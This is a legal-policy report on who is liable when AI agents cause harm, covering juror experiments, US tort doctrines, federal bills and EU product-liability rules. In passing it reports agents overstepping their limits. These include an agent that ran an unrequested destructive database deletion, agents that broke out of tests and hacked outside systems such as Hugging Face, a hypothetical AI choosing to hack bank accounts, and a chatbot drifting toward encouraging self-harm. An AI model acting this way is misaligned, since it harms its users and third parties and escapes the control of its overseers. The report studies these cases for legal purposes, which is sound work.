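When several layers pass the but-for test, a judge or jury may rely on common sense to choose between them. Carro and Lagnado studied how people do this. They told 50 British and American adults about a user who asks an AI system to make money and a system that decides by itself to hack bank accounts. On a scale from 0 to 100, participants rated the AI's causal role at 80 and the user's at 42, and they also blamed the AI more.

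In a further experiment with about 160 people, the researchers varied how much the AI decided.

| Who chose what | AI's causal role | User's causal role |
|---|---|---|
| The user chose both the goal and the hacking | 62 | 82 |
| The user chose the goal and the AI chose the hacking | 80 | 51 |
| The AI chose both | 78 | 48 |

Participants shifted responsibility to the AI when it chose the method, but the shift was not significantly different when it also chose the goal. When the user ordered the hacking, participants thought the loss would have been about as unlikely without the user as without the AI, yet they rated the user as more of a cause. Their but-for judgments alone therefore did not determine their ratings of causation.

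Carro and Lagnado also swapped the roles, so the AI gave the instruction and a person carried it out. Participants then rated the person as more causal, even for the same act. When the story included the AI's developer, participants gave the developer a large causal role, which reduced the user's share but not the AI's. When the researchers split the AI into a language model and a component that took actions, participants gave the acting component the larger role.

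If jurors think the same way, they may be more willing to blame a company like Cursor than one like Anthropic for an agent's destructive command, and may place little blame on users if the agent chose the method. They may also assign much of the responsibility to the AI itself, which cannot pay damages. A judge would have to tell them to divide that responsibility among people and companies.

The experiments measured people's intuitions and don't show how courts would decide. Participants read a short story that stated exactly what everyone did, whereas a jury would hear conflicting experts and receive instructions on the law. The story also involved a crime, and ratings might be quite different for an accidental deletion involving a careless deployer and a confusing token menu.

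### When one company built and ran the agent

In the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, it matters less which layer failed. OpenAI had built the models and was running them in its own test, so it was both developer and deployer. Once investigators had connected the attack to OpenAI, they had little further to trace, because OpenAI would be largely responsible whether the model, the scaffold or the test system had failed.

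Fault and intent remained open questions. A negligence claim would depend on whether OpenAI had taken reasonable care to contain its agents, and whether better containment would have stopped them. Foreseeability would be easier to show, since a company that tests its agents' hacking skills can expect them to attempt a hack. A claim under a hacking law might require proof that a person intended the break-in. Stan (2026), in *When a rogue AI agent hacks a company, who is liable?*, reports that models from both OpenAI and Anthropic had broken out of tests and entered other organisations' systems, and concludes that nobody is sure who is liable if no human told the agent to break in.

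Tracing the cause and establishing liability are therefore different problems. In the PocketOS case, the claimant would have to choose among several companies, each plausibly at fault. In the Hugging Face case, better tracing would not settle whether the one company responsible had done anything the law forbids.

### Is tracing often impossible?

Some scholars think the law should stop relying on tracing in many AI cases. *Fluid Agency in AI Systems* (Mukherjee and Chang, 2026) argues that modern AI systems have "fluid agency", meaning that their behaviour is partly random, develops in response to the user, and changes with the situation. As a result, human and machine contributions can become too entangled to separate reliably, which Mukherjee and Chang call "unmappability".

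They propose treating human and AI contributions as equivalent when assigning rights and responsibility, wherever reasonable record keeping has failed to separate them. In tort law, they would replace unworkable inquiries into causation with strict liability for whole enterprises, or with no-fault schemes for particular industries, which compensate victims whether or not anyone was careless.

PocketOS is a poor example of unmappability because the human and machine contributions were easy to separate. By Crane's account, no human asked for the deletion, and Railway could identify the exact command and the token that authorised it. The hard part was deciding whether to hold Anthropic, Cursor, Railway or PocketOS responsible, and a theory about separating people from machines does not help with that.

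The theory fits better where a person and an AI system influence each other over a long period. Yao discusses a companion chatbot that drifts towards encouraging self-harm over many conversations with a vulnerable user. Each reply depends on what the user wrote earlier, and the user's messages may depend on earlier replies, so even a perfect log might not show whose contribution mattered most.

Random behaviour makes a single run hard to interpret, but experts can still measure how often each version fails, so it is a weaker reason to give up on tracing. Behaviour that develops over time is a bigger obstacle, because an investigator may not be able to recreate the system as it was. Whether they can depends partly on what the company saved, as Pakhomov and Nijkamp's random numbers show.

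The technical evidence does not support the claim that tracing is usually impossible. People agree closely about the cause of failure in fairly short runs, and *CausalFlow* found that a few steps often decide the result. But Shen and colleagues' restarts show that confident answers about long runs can be wrong, and reruns may give only a probability. For many claimants, the cost of an investigation and a share of causation below one half will be more serious obstacles.

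A no-fault scheme would help the claimant whose reruns show 30 deletions against 20, because the claimant would not have to prove that the careful version would have left the data intact. Some tracing would still be necessary. The car rental business would have to show that an AI agent, rather than a faulty disk or a careless employee, deleted its bookings, and the scheme's administrators would have to decide which industry's fund should pay.

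## American rules for uncertain causes and divided fault

A no-fault scheme would need new legislation, but American courts already have rules to help claimants who cannot prove exactly who did what. These rules come from cases about falling barrels, hunting accidents and prescription drugs. Each relaxes a different part of what a claimant must prove, so a rule that helps one victim of an AI agent may not help another.

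### Inferring carelessness from the accident

In *Byrne v. Boadle* (1863), a barrel fell from an upper window of a flour dealer's premises in Liverpool and hit a man walking past. He could not show what anybody inside had done wrong, but the English court held that he did not have to, because barrels don't ordinarily fall out of warehouses unless somebody has been careless. Lawyers call this inference res ipsa loquitur, Latin for "the thing speaks for itself". American courts traditionally allow it if the accident is of a kind that rarely happens without carelessness, the defendant alone controlled whatever caused it, and the claimant did not bring it about. In most states, the jury may then infer carelessness but does not have to.

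The attack on Hugging Face would meet the control requirement fairly easily, because OpenAI was both developer and deployer. The PocketOS deletion would not, because Anthropic, Cursor, Railway and PocketOS each controlled only part of what went wrong.

Courts have sometimes relaxed the requirement of exclusive control. In *Escola v. Coca Cola Bottling Co.* (1944), a bottle exploded in a waitress's hand after the company delivered it to her restaurant. California's Supreme Court allowed the inference because the evidence suggested that nobody had damaged the bottle since delivery. A stored bottle changes little, but a scaffold maker changes how a model behaves by giving it instructions and tools, and the agent then reads files that the model's developer has never seen. The developer could argue that its product was no longer in its original condition.

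The same court went further later that year in *Ybarra v. Spangard*. A patient woke from an appendix operation with an injured shoulder and could not know which of the doctors and nurses was responsible. The court allowed an inference against everyone who had charge of him while he was unconscious, and left them to explain what had happened. A car rental business that lost its bookings in the PocketOS deletion is in a similar position, because the companies behind the agent have the logs and the business does not. But hospital staff share responsibility for a patient, while the companies behind an agent usually work under separate contracts and may have no relationship with the victim. Courts have rarely extended *Ybarra* beyond medicine.

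The random behaviour of AI agents also weakens the inference from accident to carelessness. Suppose half of all scaffold makers are careless, and their agents delete a database three times in every 10,000 tasks, while a careful company's agents do so once. If all companies handle the same number of tasks, three quarters of the deletions involve a careless company, so a jury could reasonably infer carelessness. If only one company in ten is careless, the share falls to a quarter, and the inference would usually be wrong. Even in the first case, one in three of the careless companies' deletions would have happened even with proper care, so carelessness caused only half of all deletions. A jury could therefore be right that a company was careless even though its carelessness did not cause the deletion.

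### When either of two defendants could have done it

In *Summers v. Tice* (1948), two hunters fired shotguns at a quail in the direction of their companion, and a pellet hit him in the eye. Both had been careless, but nobody could tell which gun the pellet had come from. Each hunter was 50% likely to have caused the injury, so under the ordinary rule the victim would have lost against both. California's Supreme Court instead required each hunter to prove that he had not fired the pellet. Neither could, so both were liable for the whole injury. Lawyers call this rule alternative liability.

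Suppose agents from two companies have access to a client's server. Neither company has restricted what its agent may delete, and one of the agents wipes a disk. The server's log records the deletion but not which agent ordered it. If the client can show that both companies were careless, each would have to prove that its agent did not wipe the disk. The rule might work better here than it did for the hunters, who knew no more than their victim about whose pellet it was. A company may have its own logs showing whether its agent was responsible, and the rule gives it a reason to keep them, since it can't clear itself without them.

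Alternative liability requires every defendant to have been careless, so it does not fit a dispute between a model developer and a scaffold maker if only one of them may have been. Courts also usually want all the possible culprits in the case. Shambaugh could not have relied on the rule against the developers whose models MJ Rathbun's deployer had switched between, because supplying a model is not careless in itself. The rule is also harder to justify as the number of possible culprits grows. With 20 agents on the server, each would have only a 5% chance of being responsible, but its maker could have to pay all the damages.

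### Dividing damages by market share

California's Supreme Court faced a much larger group of possible culprits in *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980). Pregnant women had taken DES, a drug intended to prevent miscarriage, and some of their daughters developed cancer many years later. About 200 companies had made the drug, and few daughters could find out which company's pills their mothers had taken. The court allowed a daughter to sue the makers of a substantial share of the DES on the market. Each company would pay a share of her damages equal to its market share, unless it proved that it could not have made the pills her mother took.

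The rule relies on DES being interchangeable. The companies had made it from the same formula, so a company that sold 20% of the pills had probably caused about 20% of the injuries. It might pay the wrong victims, but over many cases it would pay roughly the right total. This resembles proportional liability to the prescription agent's patients, except that the daughters knew DES had harmed them but not which company had made it.

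AI models are not interchangeable. Suppose one developer has 80% of a market and another has 20%, but the smaller developer's agents are four times as likely to cause an accident. Each developer's agents then cause 80 accidents a year, at $100,000 each, for a total of $8 million of harm per developer. The victims can never find out whose model was involved. If courts divide the damages by market share, the larger developer pays $12.8 million and the smaller one $3.2 million. If the smaller developer halved its accidents, it would prevent $4 million of harm but save only $0.8 million in damages.

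A court could correct this by multiplying each developer's market share by its accident rate, which would make each pay half. But if nobody can tell which model caused which accident, the court would have to get the accident rates from tests. New York's highest court raised a related problem in *Hamilton v. Beretta* (2001) when it refused to apply market shares to handguns, noting that guns are not identical and that the makers had not all marketed them in the same way.

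Copies of an open-weight model are interchangeable, since every hosting company can run the same weights. But a victim would rarely need *Sindell* to sue the model's developer, because the developer is the same no matter who ran the copy. The rule could help only in a claim against the hosting companies, and only if they had done something wrong.

### When one defendant has no money

The PocketOS case raises a different problem because several companies may have contributed to the same loss. Joint and several liability lets the victim collect the whole award from any one of them. That company can then seek repayment of the others' shares, called contribution, but it can't recover a share from a company with no money.

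In *Walt Disney World Co. v. Wood* (1987), a woman was driving a small car on a Disney racetrack when her fiancé rammed her from behind. The jury found him 85% at fault, her 14% and Disney 1%. Florida's Supreme Court applied joint and several liability and upheld a judgment that made Disney pay 86% of her damages. Florida has since abolished the rule in most cases, and many other states have abolished or restricted it. California, for example, keeps it for financial losses such as medical bills but not for pain and suffering.

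Under proportionate liability, the main alternative to joint and several liability, each defendant pays only its own share. Suppose an agent causes a $100,000 loss, and a jury finds its deployer 30% at fault and a penniless user 70%. The victim can collect the full $100,000 from the deployer under joint and several liability, but only $30,000 under proportionate liability. Because the user can't pay, the choice of rule determines whether the deployer or the victim bears the user's $70,000 share.

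Some laws take a middle course. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim* (Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) cites statutes and model rules that divide a missing share among everyone else in proportion to their fault, including a victim who was partly to blame. Other states apply joint and several liability only to a defendant whose fault exceeds a threshold, often half. The table shows what the victim would collect under each rule.

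| Rule | Deployer 30% at fault, user 70% | Victim 10% at fault, deployer 30%, user 60% |
|---|---|---|
| Joint and several liability | $100,000 | $90,000 |
| The others absorb the user's share in proportion to their fault | $100,000 | $75,000 |
| Joint and several liability only above 50% fault | $30,000 | $30,000 |
| Proportionate liability | $30,000 | $30,000 |

The choice of rule also affects how careful the deployer is. A $500 check that removes a 1% chance of the accident prevents $1,000 of expected harm. The check reduces the deployer's expected liability by $1,000 under joint and several liability, but by only $300 under proportionate liability, so under the proportionate rule the deployer skips it.

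Joint and several liability doesn't help the victim if the only solvent company was not at fault. It also applies only to the part of a harm that a court cannot divide. If PocketOS could have recovered everything but one day's bookings from a proper backup, a company responsible only for the missing backup would owe nothing for that day. The victim must still prove that each company it sues was a cause of the harm, so the rule can help when a defendant can't pay but not when nobody can trace the cause.

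Critics consider it unfair that a company 1% at fault may have to pay nearly all the damages. The rule may also lead a deployer to withdraw useful services from users it cannot supervise, as upstream liability can. The case for the rule is stronger when the company could have prevented the whole loss, because its percentage of fault then measures its blame, not how much of the harm it could have avoided.

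### How mock jurors divided the blame

A jury sets all of these percentages, and jurors may want to blame the AI system itself, which cannot pay. Nguyen and colleagues recruited 199 Americans online for an experiment testing what happens to that blame. Each participant judged two of four stories. In the first, a scammer clones a voice to fake a kidnapping. In the second, a man with kidney problems follows a weight-loss plan that his friend got from a chatbot. In the third, an editor gives an author's manuscript to an AI system that leaks it. In the fourth, an AI system deletes a business's data from a shared server.

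Participants first learned to treat conduct as legal fault only if it was careless, made a difference to the outcome and led to a foreseeable kind of harm. In phase one, they divided 100% of the fault among the victim, the deployer, the user and the AI system. In phase two, the researchers told them that an AI system is not a legal person and cannot bear fault, and asked them to divide the fault again among the other three. In phase three, participants learned how the law would turn their percentages into money and could change their answers. An on-screen calculator showed what each party would pay.

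Of the 190 participants who passed comprehension checks on both of their stories, 69 (36%) assigned some fault to the AI system in at least one story. They did so most often for the leaked manuscript and the lost data (nearly 40% of answers each), and less often for the kidnapping (16%) and the weight-loss plan (10%). One participant gave the AI 65% of the fault for the lost data because it had deleted the files "without checking with anyone first." People who thought of AI systems as more capable of planning or feeling were at most slightly more likely to blame them.

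How often participants then moved the blame to the wrong party depends on where it should have gone. Three participants who read about the manuscript all first assigned 10% of the fault to the victim, 40% to the deployer, 35% to the user and 15% to the AI, but they reassigned the AI's 15% differently. The table also shows what each answer would mean for a $100,000 loss if the user had no money.

| Second answer (victim / deployer / user) | Victim collects under proportionate liability | Victim collects under joint and several liability |
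|---|---|---|
| 10% / 55% / 35% | $55,000 | $90,000 |
| 12% / 47% / 41% | $47,000 | $88,000 |
| 25% / 30% / 45% | $30,000 | $75,000 |

The participant in the top row moved the AI's whole share to the deployer, as the law would if it treated the AI like an employee. In a Pennsylvania case that Nguyen and colleagues describe, a jury put 19% of the fault on an employee and 45% on the employer, and the court held the employer liable for all 64%. By that standard, blame "leaked" to the victim or the user in 71 of the 97 answers (73%) that had blamed the AI. It went to the user alone in 31, to the victim alone in 23 and to both in 17.

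The participant in the middle row scaled up everyone else's share to fill the gap. If that is the right standard, only answers like the one in the bottom row count as leakage, because there the victim and the user took on more than their proportionate shares. Nguyen and colleagues found this in 26 of 95 answers, or 27%. They left out two answers that gave the AI all the fault, since there were no other shares to scale up.

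The 73% figure probably overstates the problem. In the kidnapping and weight-loss stories, which produced 25 of the 97 answers, the deployer by design had not contributed to the harm at all. A participant who kept the deployer's share of blame at zero in those stories would count as leaking blame, although that answer may well be correct under a negligence rule. The 27% figure is harder to dismiss, because it counts only people who shifted blame towards the victim or the user after learning that the AI could not bear it.

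### Whether jurors adjust fault to reach a result

Legal thresholds give jurors a reason to choose fault percentages strategically, since a sympathetic juror could help the victim a great deal by moving a few points. In a few states, a victim who is even 1% at fault collects nothing, a rule called contributory negligence. In others, a victim who is 50% or more at fault collects nothing. Joint and several liability creates thresholds too, since a deployer may owe only its own share of the award at 50% fault but all of it at 51%.

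Nguyen and colleagues taught a third of the participants, the control group, only rules without such thresholds, and taught the rest one of four rules with a threshold. In the last phase, only 10 of the 258 answers (3.9%) from those taught a threshold rule crossed the relevant threshold, compared with 3 of 131 (2.3%) in the control group. No single rule had a statistically significant effect. With all four combined, the share of answers on the side that favoured the victim rose by 3.9 percentage points, with a plausible range from 0.3 to 7.6.

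The few participants who crossed a threshold didn't mention money when explaining why. One raised the deployer's fault from 10% to the 51% threshold and assumed for the first time that the deployer had promised to keep the manuscript safe. Another lowered a victim's fault from 50% to 49% and repeated that the victim had ignored two emails about backups.

Nguyen and colleagues conclude that legislators could restore joint and several liability for careless deployers and users of generative AI without tempting jurors to invent fault. Nevada and Oregon already make a similar exception for some pollution cases. As the table shows, the proposal would help victims when blame shifts to a user who can't pay, but it can't recover what is lost when blame shifts to the victims themselves.

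The evidence about jurors' restraint is weaker than the evidence about leakage. For the rule with a 51% threshold, the results are consistent with an increase of up to 15 points in answers that favour the victim. Few participants were close enough to the contributory negligence threshold to be tempted, since only 23% of the relevant answers gave the victim between 1% and 20% of the fault. Nguyen and colleagues cite Best and Donohue's 2012 study of real verdicts, which found that juries were less likely to put a victim above 50% fault in states where that would bar the claim. The study could not rule out other differences between the states as the cause.

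The participants were not typical jurors either. All had at least a bachelor's degree and had completed at least 100 online studies, and 94 of the 312 people who opened the survey quit before finishing. They heard no witnesses and did not deliberate with other jurors. The stories also treated the company behind the AI as one party, because the researchers expected developers and deployers to settle their shares by contract, so the experiment can't show how jurors would choose between a developer like Anthropic and a deployer like Cursor.

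### What new laws and bills would change

California's AB 316, in force since January 2026, bars defendants from blaming an AI system's autonomy for harm. According to the website Humanoid Liability, they can still argue that they took ordinary care or that the claimant shares the fault. In the PocketOS case, Cursor could therefore blame PocketOS's choice of token.

In May 2026, Colorado replaced its AI Act with a law on automated decisions that takes effect on 1 January 2027. Nguyen and colleagues report that, in discrimination claims under state law, the new law divides responsibility between developers and deployers according to their relative fault. A court would use this rule to divide damages when, for example, a lender uses another company's software to reject applicants. The rule does not help an applicant prove what caused the rejection, and by itself it does not protect the applicant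 if a defendant can't pay.

The AI Agent Accountability Act, a federal bill from Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy, would cover cases where an agent hacks a system that nobody meant it to enter, so that no one has committed a legal wrong. The bill would amend the main hacking statute, according to *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊* (葉, 2026), a Chinese-language report. Developers would face civil and criminal liability if they knew or should have known that an agent could hack and failed to take reasonable steps to prevent it. Operators would be liable if they knew that their agent would recklessly cause such damage. A claimant would not have to prove that anyone at OpenAI intended the attack on Hugging Face, but would still have to show that OpenAI's safeguards were unreasonable. *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say* (Graham, 2026) describes the bill as introduced,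 while Hawley's news release of 1 October, carried by Targeted News Service, says only that the senators announced it.

Hawley had already introduced a broader bill, the *AI LEAD Act*, in the U.S. Senate with the Democrat Dick Durbin in September 2025. The bill, *S. 2937* (2025), went to the Judiciary Committee. Drug and Device Law Blog (2025) lists its four grounds for suing a developer: negligent design, negligent failure to warn, breach of an express promise about the product, and strict liability for a dangerous defect. The bill counts financial and reputational injury as harm, so it could help people like the gym customer and Shambaugh, whose losses fit badly into ordinary negligence law.

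It would also make causation easier to prove. A court could infer that a defect caused the harm, without proof of a specific defect, if such incidents ordinarily result from defects and this one did not result solely from other causes. This rule resembles res ipsa loquitur but does not require exclusive control. In the PocketOS case, a badly chosen token would not defeat the inference if a defect had also contributed.

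The inference would be optional, however, and would not show whose product was defective. The bill's definition of an AI system seems broad enough to cover both models and scaffolds, so Anthropic and Cursor could each say that the defect was in the other's product. As drafted, the inference applies to negligent design claims but not to strict liability claims. The defect must also have existed when the developer sold or distributed the product. That may be hard to establish because an AI system can change after its release, as UIC Law Library's *AI as a Product* points out.

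The *AI LEAD Act*'s strongest provisions cover developers who cannot pay or be reached. If a developer is not part of the case because it is insolvent or outside the court's jurisdiction, the deployer may have to pay whatever the developer would have owed. Before offering an AI system in the United States, foreign developers would have to appoint a representative there to accept service of lawsuits, and the Attorney General would keep a public register of these representatives. That would make it easier to sue a foreign developer, but not to collect money it keeps abroad.

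The bill protects victims much less when the deployer is the one who cannot pay. If a developer and a deployer both contribute to a harm in ways the bill covers, each may be jointly and severally liable "for the portion of harm caused by that person's conduct." The wording is odd, since joint and several liability normally means liability for the whole award. Read literally, it would make a developer responsible for 30% of a $100,000 loss pay only $30,000, even if the deployer responsible for the rest had no money. Durbin and Hawley's summary of the bill, *Aligning Incentives for Leadership, Excellence, and Advancement in Development (AI LEAD) Act*, mentions joint and several liability but leaves out this limit. Unless courts ignored those words, the bill would protect victims when the developer is missing but not when the deployer cannot pay, which is likely to be the more common problem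 with AI agents.

The bill would also help customers with small claims. It allows class actions and makes contract terms unenforceable if they waive a customer's rights or rule out a forum or procedure for bringing a claim. Those terms probably include many of the arbitration clauses that prevent customers from combining $30 claims.

### Strict liability still requires a cause

Representative Lori Trahan's draft CLAIM Act would go further than the Hawley-Murphy bill by making developers liable even if they took reasonable care. Wu (2026), in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*, reports that the draft would make it easier for third parties to sue developers whose agents harm them. For example, if an agent broke into someone's account, that person would no longer need to show what the developer should have done differently.

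The Future of Life Institute's model bill would also impose strict liability, but only on developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and only for catastrophes, whether the harm came from one event or accumulated over 12 months. Victims would not have to prove a defect. If several covered developers had contributed to the model, each would be jointly and severally liable for the whole harm and could then recover the others' shares. The bill exempts deployers, users and tool providers, so victims would not have to pursue many small companies.

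The table compares the six measures by the obstacle they mainly address.

| Measure | Status in December 2026 | Main obstacle it addresses | What a claimant must still show |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's AB 316 | In force | The excuse that the AI acted autonomously | Fault or defect, and cause |
| Colorado's relative-fault rule | Takes effect January 2027 | Dividing fault in discrimination cases | Unlawful discrimination, and cause |
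| AI LEAD Act | Senate bill | Proof of a defect, and developers who are insolvent or abroad | That the accident points to a defect, and whose product it was |
| Hawley-Murphy bill | Announced October 2026 | The need to prove intent after a hack | Inadequate safeguards or a reckless operator, and whose agent it was |
| CLAIM Act | Draft | Proof of carelessness | That the developer's agent caused the harm |
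| Future of Life Institute's bill | Model legislation | Proof of carelessness or defect, and one developer's inability to pay | A catastrophe that a covered model caused |

None of the federal proposals is law, and any bill Congress has not passed by the end of its term on 3 January 2027 will lapse.

Under strict liability, claimants do not have to prove fault, but they must still prove causation. It would therefore help a claimant who cannot show that a missing safeguard would have prevented the harm, but not the 140 patients who cannot show that the prescription agent caused their reactions.

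Strict liability can even make the existing doctrines harder to use. The court in *Summers* could justify shifting the burden of proof because both hunters had done something wrong. If developers are liable without fault, several of them may have only sold a lawful product that the victim cannot rule out as the cause. A court might still shift the burden to them, as *Sindell* did for drug makers, but that would require a further change in the law. The difficulty would be greatest after a catastrophe such as an engineered pandemic, when investigators might never learn whether the attacker had used an AI model.

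## The European presumptions of defect and causation

Even under strict liability, the claimant usually has to prove what caused a harm, and loses if nobody can establish the cause. The European Union has tried to shift some of this risk to companies through rebuttable presumptions. Under these, a court treats a fact as proved once the claimant has shown certain other facts, unless the defendant disproves it.

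The European Commission proposed two directives in September 2022, which are EU laws that each member state carries out through its own legislation. One would have helped people suing over carelessness involving AI, but the Commission withdrew it in 2025. The other, on strict liability for defective products, became law in 2024 and covers products that reach the market from 9 December 2026.

### The link that the withdrawn draft would have presumed

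Someone who sues for carelessness involving an AI system has to prove two causal links:

**defendant's fault → what the AI system did → damage**

The European Commission's *AI Liability Directive* (2022) concerned the first link, between a company's fault and its agent's behavior. A victim may be able to prove that a company left out a safeguard and that its agent then did something harmful, but not that the safeguard would have changed what the agent did. Article 4 would have required courts to presume that link under three conditions.

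The claimant had to prove that the defendant was at fault, which meant breaching a legal duty directly intended to prevent the kind of damage that occurred. It also had to be "reasonably likely" that this fault had influenced what the AI system did or failed to do. Finally, the claimant had to prove that the system's behaviour had caused the damage.

Suppose a company breaks a rule on where an AI system may operate, and the system causes damage outside the permitted area. The European Commission thought it reasonably likely that this fault had influenced the system. If the company had only failed to file documents with a regulator, there would be no presumption, because the missing paperwork probably didn't change what the system did.

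The draft did not cover cases where an AI system only gave advice and a person acted on it, because the Commission thought causation was no harder to prove in those cases than in cases without AI. AI agents usually take actions themselves, so the draft would have covered most claims over those actions.

Article 3 would sometimes have spared claimants from proving fault. It would have allowed courts to order companies to disclose evidence about a high-risk AI system that might have caused damage. If a defendant disobeyed, the court would have presumed the breach of duty that the evidence was meant to prove. The defendant could still have tried to show that it had been careful.

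Victims could have asked a court to order disclosure before deciding whether to sue, provided they had facts that made a claim plausible and the company had already refused their own request for the evidence. That refusal alone would not have created a presumption of fault. Once a case had begun, courts could also have ordered companies to preserve evidence. They could have ordered companies outside the lawsuit to disclose evidence, but only after the claimant had made a proper attempt to get it from the defendant. All these orders would have had to be necessary and proportionate, and courts would have had to consider trade secrets.

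### High-risk systems, other systems and private users

The AI Act, the EU's main law on AI safety, places extra duties on companies that supply or use high-risk systems, such as those that select job applicants. Under the draft, a claimant suing the supplier of such a system could rely only on breaches of the Act's rules on training data quality, transparency, human oversight, accuracy, security and prompt correction of known problems. A company that used the system could be at fault if, for example, it ignored the instructions or fed the system irrelevant data.

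The presumption of causation also depended on the kind of system and who was using it.

| Claim | When a court would presume the first link, if the three conditions held |
|---|---|
| High-risk system | Unless the defendant showed that the claimant could reasonably obtain enough evidence and expertise to prove it |
| Any other AI system | Only if the court found it excessively difficult for the claimant to prove |
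| Private person using an AI system | Only if that person had materially interfered with how it operated, or had failed to set its operating conditions when required and able to do so |

The exception for high-risk systems gave companies a reason to keep good records, since a company with clear and available records could avoid the presumption. The rule for private users protected people who bought an AI system and simply switched it on.

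The Commission had considered stronger measures, but most businesses that answered its consultation thought strict liability disproportionate, and businesses also warned against shifting the whole burden of proof to them. The Commission chose rebuttable presumptions as the "least interventionist tool" and planned to review after five years whether some AI systems needed strict liability and compulsory insurance.

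### Why the Commission withdrew it

The Commission announced the withdrawal of the proposed AI liability directive on 11 February 2025, according to Rimkute's *AI Liability After the AILD Withdrawal*. The European Parliament's history of the proposal, *AI liability directive*, dates the formal withdrawal to October 2025. Between those dates, the Parliament's consumer protection committee called the draft premature and unnecessary and asked the legal affairs committee to propose rejecting it.

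The argument revived in October 2026, when Commissioner Jozef Síkela told the Parliament that the Commission had supported the draft but that national governments were very reluctant and no agreement was in sight (Soares, 2026, *European Parliament Divided on How to Govern AI At Home and Abroad*). He said the AI Act and the new product liability rules already covered some of the same issues. According to *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026), the withdrawal was also part of a campaign to simplify EU law. Arba Kokalari, a centre-right member of the Parliament, argued that Europe already had a full set of rules in the AI Act.

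Socialist and Green members want liability rules back. Brando Benifei, who helped negotiate the AI Act, told Tech Policy Press that fines under the Act can punish a company without compensating anyone it has harmed. Soares adds that the withdrawal left the difficulty of proving fault and causation unresolved. Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green, wants a new law that would also cover the testing and development of AI. Stanciuc notes that Sam Altman has suggested a similar idea for companies whose models can carry out cyberattacks on their own.

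Síkela's account explains why the draft was unlikely to pass, but it gives no reason to think victims don't need the help. Benifei is right that regulation and compensation are different. But the product rules help many victims, so the strength of his case depends on which victims they leave out.

Two studies for the Parliament proposed broader reforms than the draft. According to the European Parliament, Philipp Hacker's 2024 study proposed extending the draft to general-purpose AI and other "high-impact" systems, and to software. Hacker discussed combining fault-based and strict liability, and recommended replacing the draft with a regulation on software liability. An EU regulation applies directly in every member state, so it would have left less room for national differences. In 2025, Andrea Bertolini's *Artificial Intelligence and Civil Liability* recommended strict liability for high-risk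 systems, with a single operator responsible to the victim.

Bertolini's approach would spare victims from working out which of several companies was at fault, but only if the system was high-risk, and many AI agents would not be. Hacker's broader scope would suit these agents better, since most of them run on general-purpose models.

### What claimants must show under the new product rules

The European Parliament and Council's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), usually called the Product Liability Directive, makes manufacturers strictly liable for defective products. It replaces a 1985 directive and explicitly treats software as a product. A product is defective if it is not as safe as people are entitled to expect or as the law requires. When deciding this, a court must consider the product's ability to learn after its release and the foreseeable effects of other products connected to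 it.

The claimant must prove the defect, the damage and the causal link between them, but Articles 9 and 10 make this easier. Once a claim is plausible, the court must require the defendant to disclose the relevant evidence it holds, as far as is necessary and proportionate. The court can also require the defendant to present the evidence in an easily understood form. The form could matter for agents, since grouping the entries in an agent's log more than doubled one model's accuracy at finding the mistake.

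The court's power to order disclosure under Article 9 is broader than the one in the withdrawn draft because it covers every product, including AI systems that are not high-risk. But it applies only after a lawsuit has begun, and only to evidence the defendant has. A claimant who sues the scaffold maker cannot use it to obtain the model developer's logs without suing the developer too. The defendant can also ask the court to make the claimant disclose evidence.

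Article 10 then contains five presumptions.

| What the claimant shows | What the court presumes |
|---|---|
| The defendant failed to disclose relevant evidence as Article 9 requires | The product was defective |
| The product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of damage | The product was defective |
| An obvious malfunction caused the damage during foreseeable use or in ordinary circumstances | The product was defective |
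| The product was defective, and the damage is typical of that defect | The defect caused the damage |
| Proof is excessively difficult despite disclosure, and a defect, a causal link or both are likely | Whichever of these is likely |

The defendant can rebut all of these presumptions. The last is the most important for complicated AI systems, and its effect will vary between countries. A German judge normally has to be convinced that a fact is true, while an Irish judge asks whether it is more likely than not. If the evidence shows a 60% chance that a defect caused the damage, an Irish claimant could win without the presumption, but a German claimant would probably need it.

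The last presumption can also help a claimant whose case as a whole is more likely wrong than right. Suppose there is a 60% chance that an agent was defective and, if it was, a 60% chance that the defect caused the damage. The chance that both are true is 36%, but a court that considered each question separately could presume both defect and causation. The same problem arises in ordinary civil claims when courts decide each element separately.

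One defence lets manufacturers escape liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time. An AI developer might try this defence after a completely new kind of failure, but it would be weak once other agents had failed in the same way.

Manufacturers usually can't avoid liability by showing that a defect appeared after the sale if it came from software still under their control. This covers both faulty updates and failures to supply necessary safety updates. The European rule suits AI agents better than the *AI LEAD Act*'s requirement that the defect exist when the developer distributed the product.

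### Losses that the directive leaves out

Only natural persons have a right to compensation, so a company cannot claim for its own losses. The European Parliament and Council also limited the kinds of damage people can claim for: death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damaged property, and lost or corrupted data. They cannot claim for the defective product itself, for property they used exclusively for work, or for data they used for work.

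If an agent deleted someone's family photographs, that person could therefore claim under the directive. PocketOS could not have claimed under it for its lost bookings, because it is a company and the data was used for professional purposes.

The directive also excludes purely financial losses, which matters for agents that spend money. It covers financial losses only if they result from damage it already covers, such as wages lost after an injury. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) notes that a company selling an agent under its own brand will be liable without fault for injuries to people, but not for money the agent loses. The same article reports that JPMorgan leaves its customers to bear the losses of its own AI agent.

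The directive also excludes free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. A hobbyist who publishes an agent's code for free is therefore not liable under these rules. A company may still be liable, because supplying software free of charge can be a commercial activity. In *Neue Produkthaftung*, Januschewsky (2026), who is about to release an app, doubts that a free tool on his business's website would qualify for the exclusion. A company that builds a free model into an agent it sells is responsible for defects in both the model and its own code.

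### How far member states have got

The directive does not by itself create duties for private companies, so its effect depends on national laws, which member states had to adopt by 9 December 2026. Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) found that only Hungary, Lithuania and Croatia had done so by summer 2026. Twelve countries had draft legislation, seven had taken initial steps, and Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal and Spain had made no known progress.

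Germany has since joined the countries that are ready. Hausding (2026), in *Abstimmung über Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts*, reports that the German parliament scheduled a vote for 8 October, and a press release, *Umfassende Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (2026), says it passed the law that week. Januschewsky reports that the law was officially published on 27 October. Austria's government had not yet sent a bill to parliament on 4 December.

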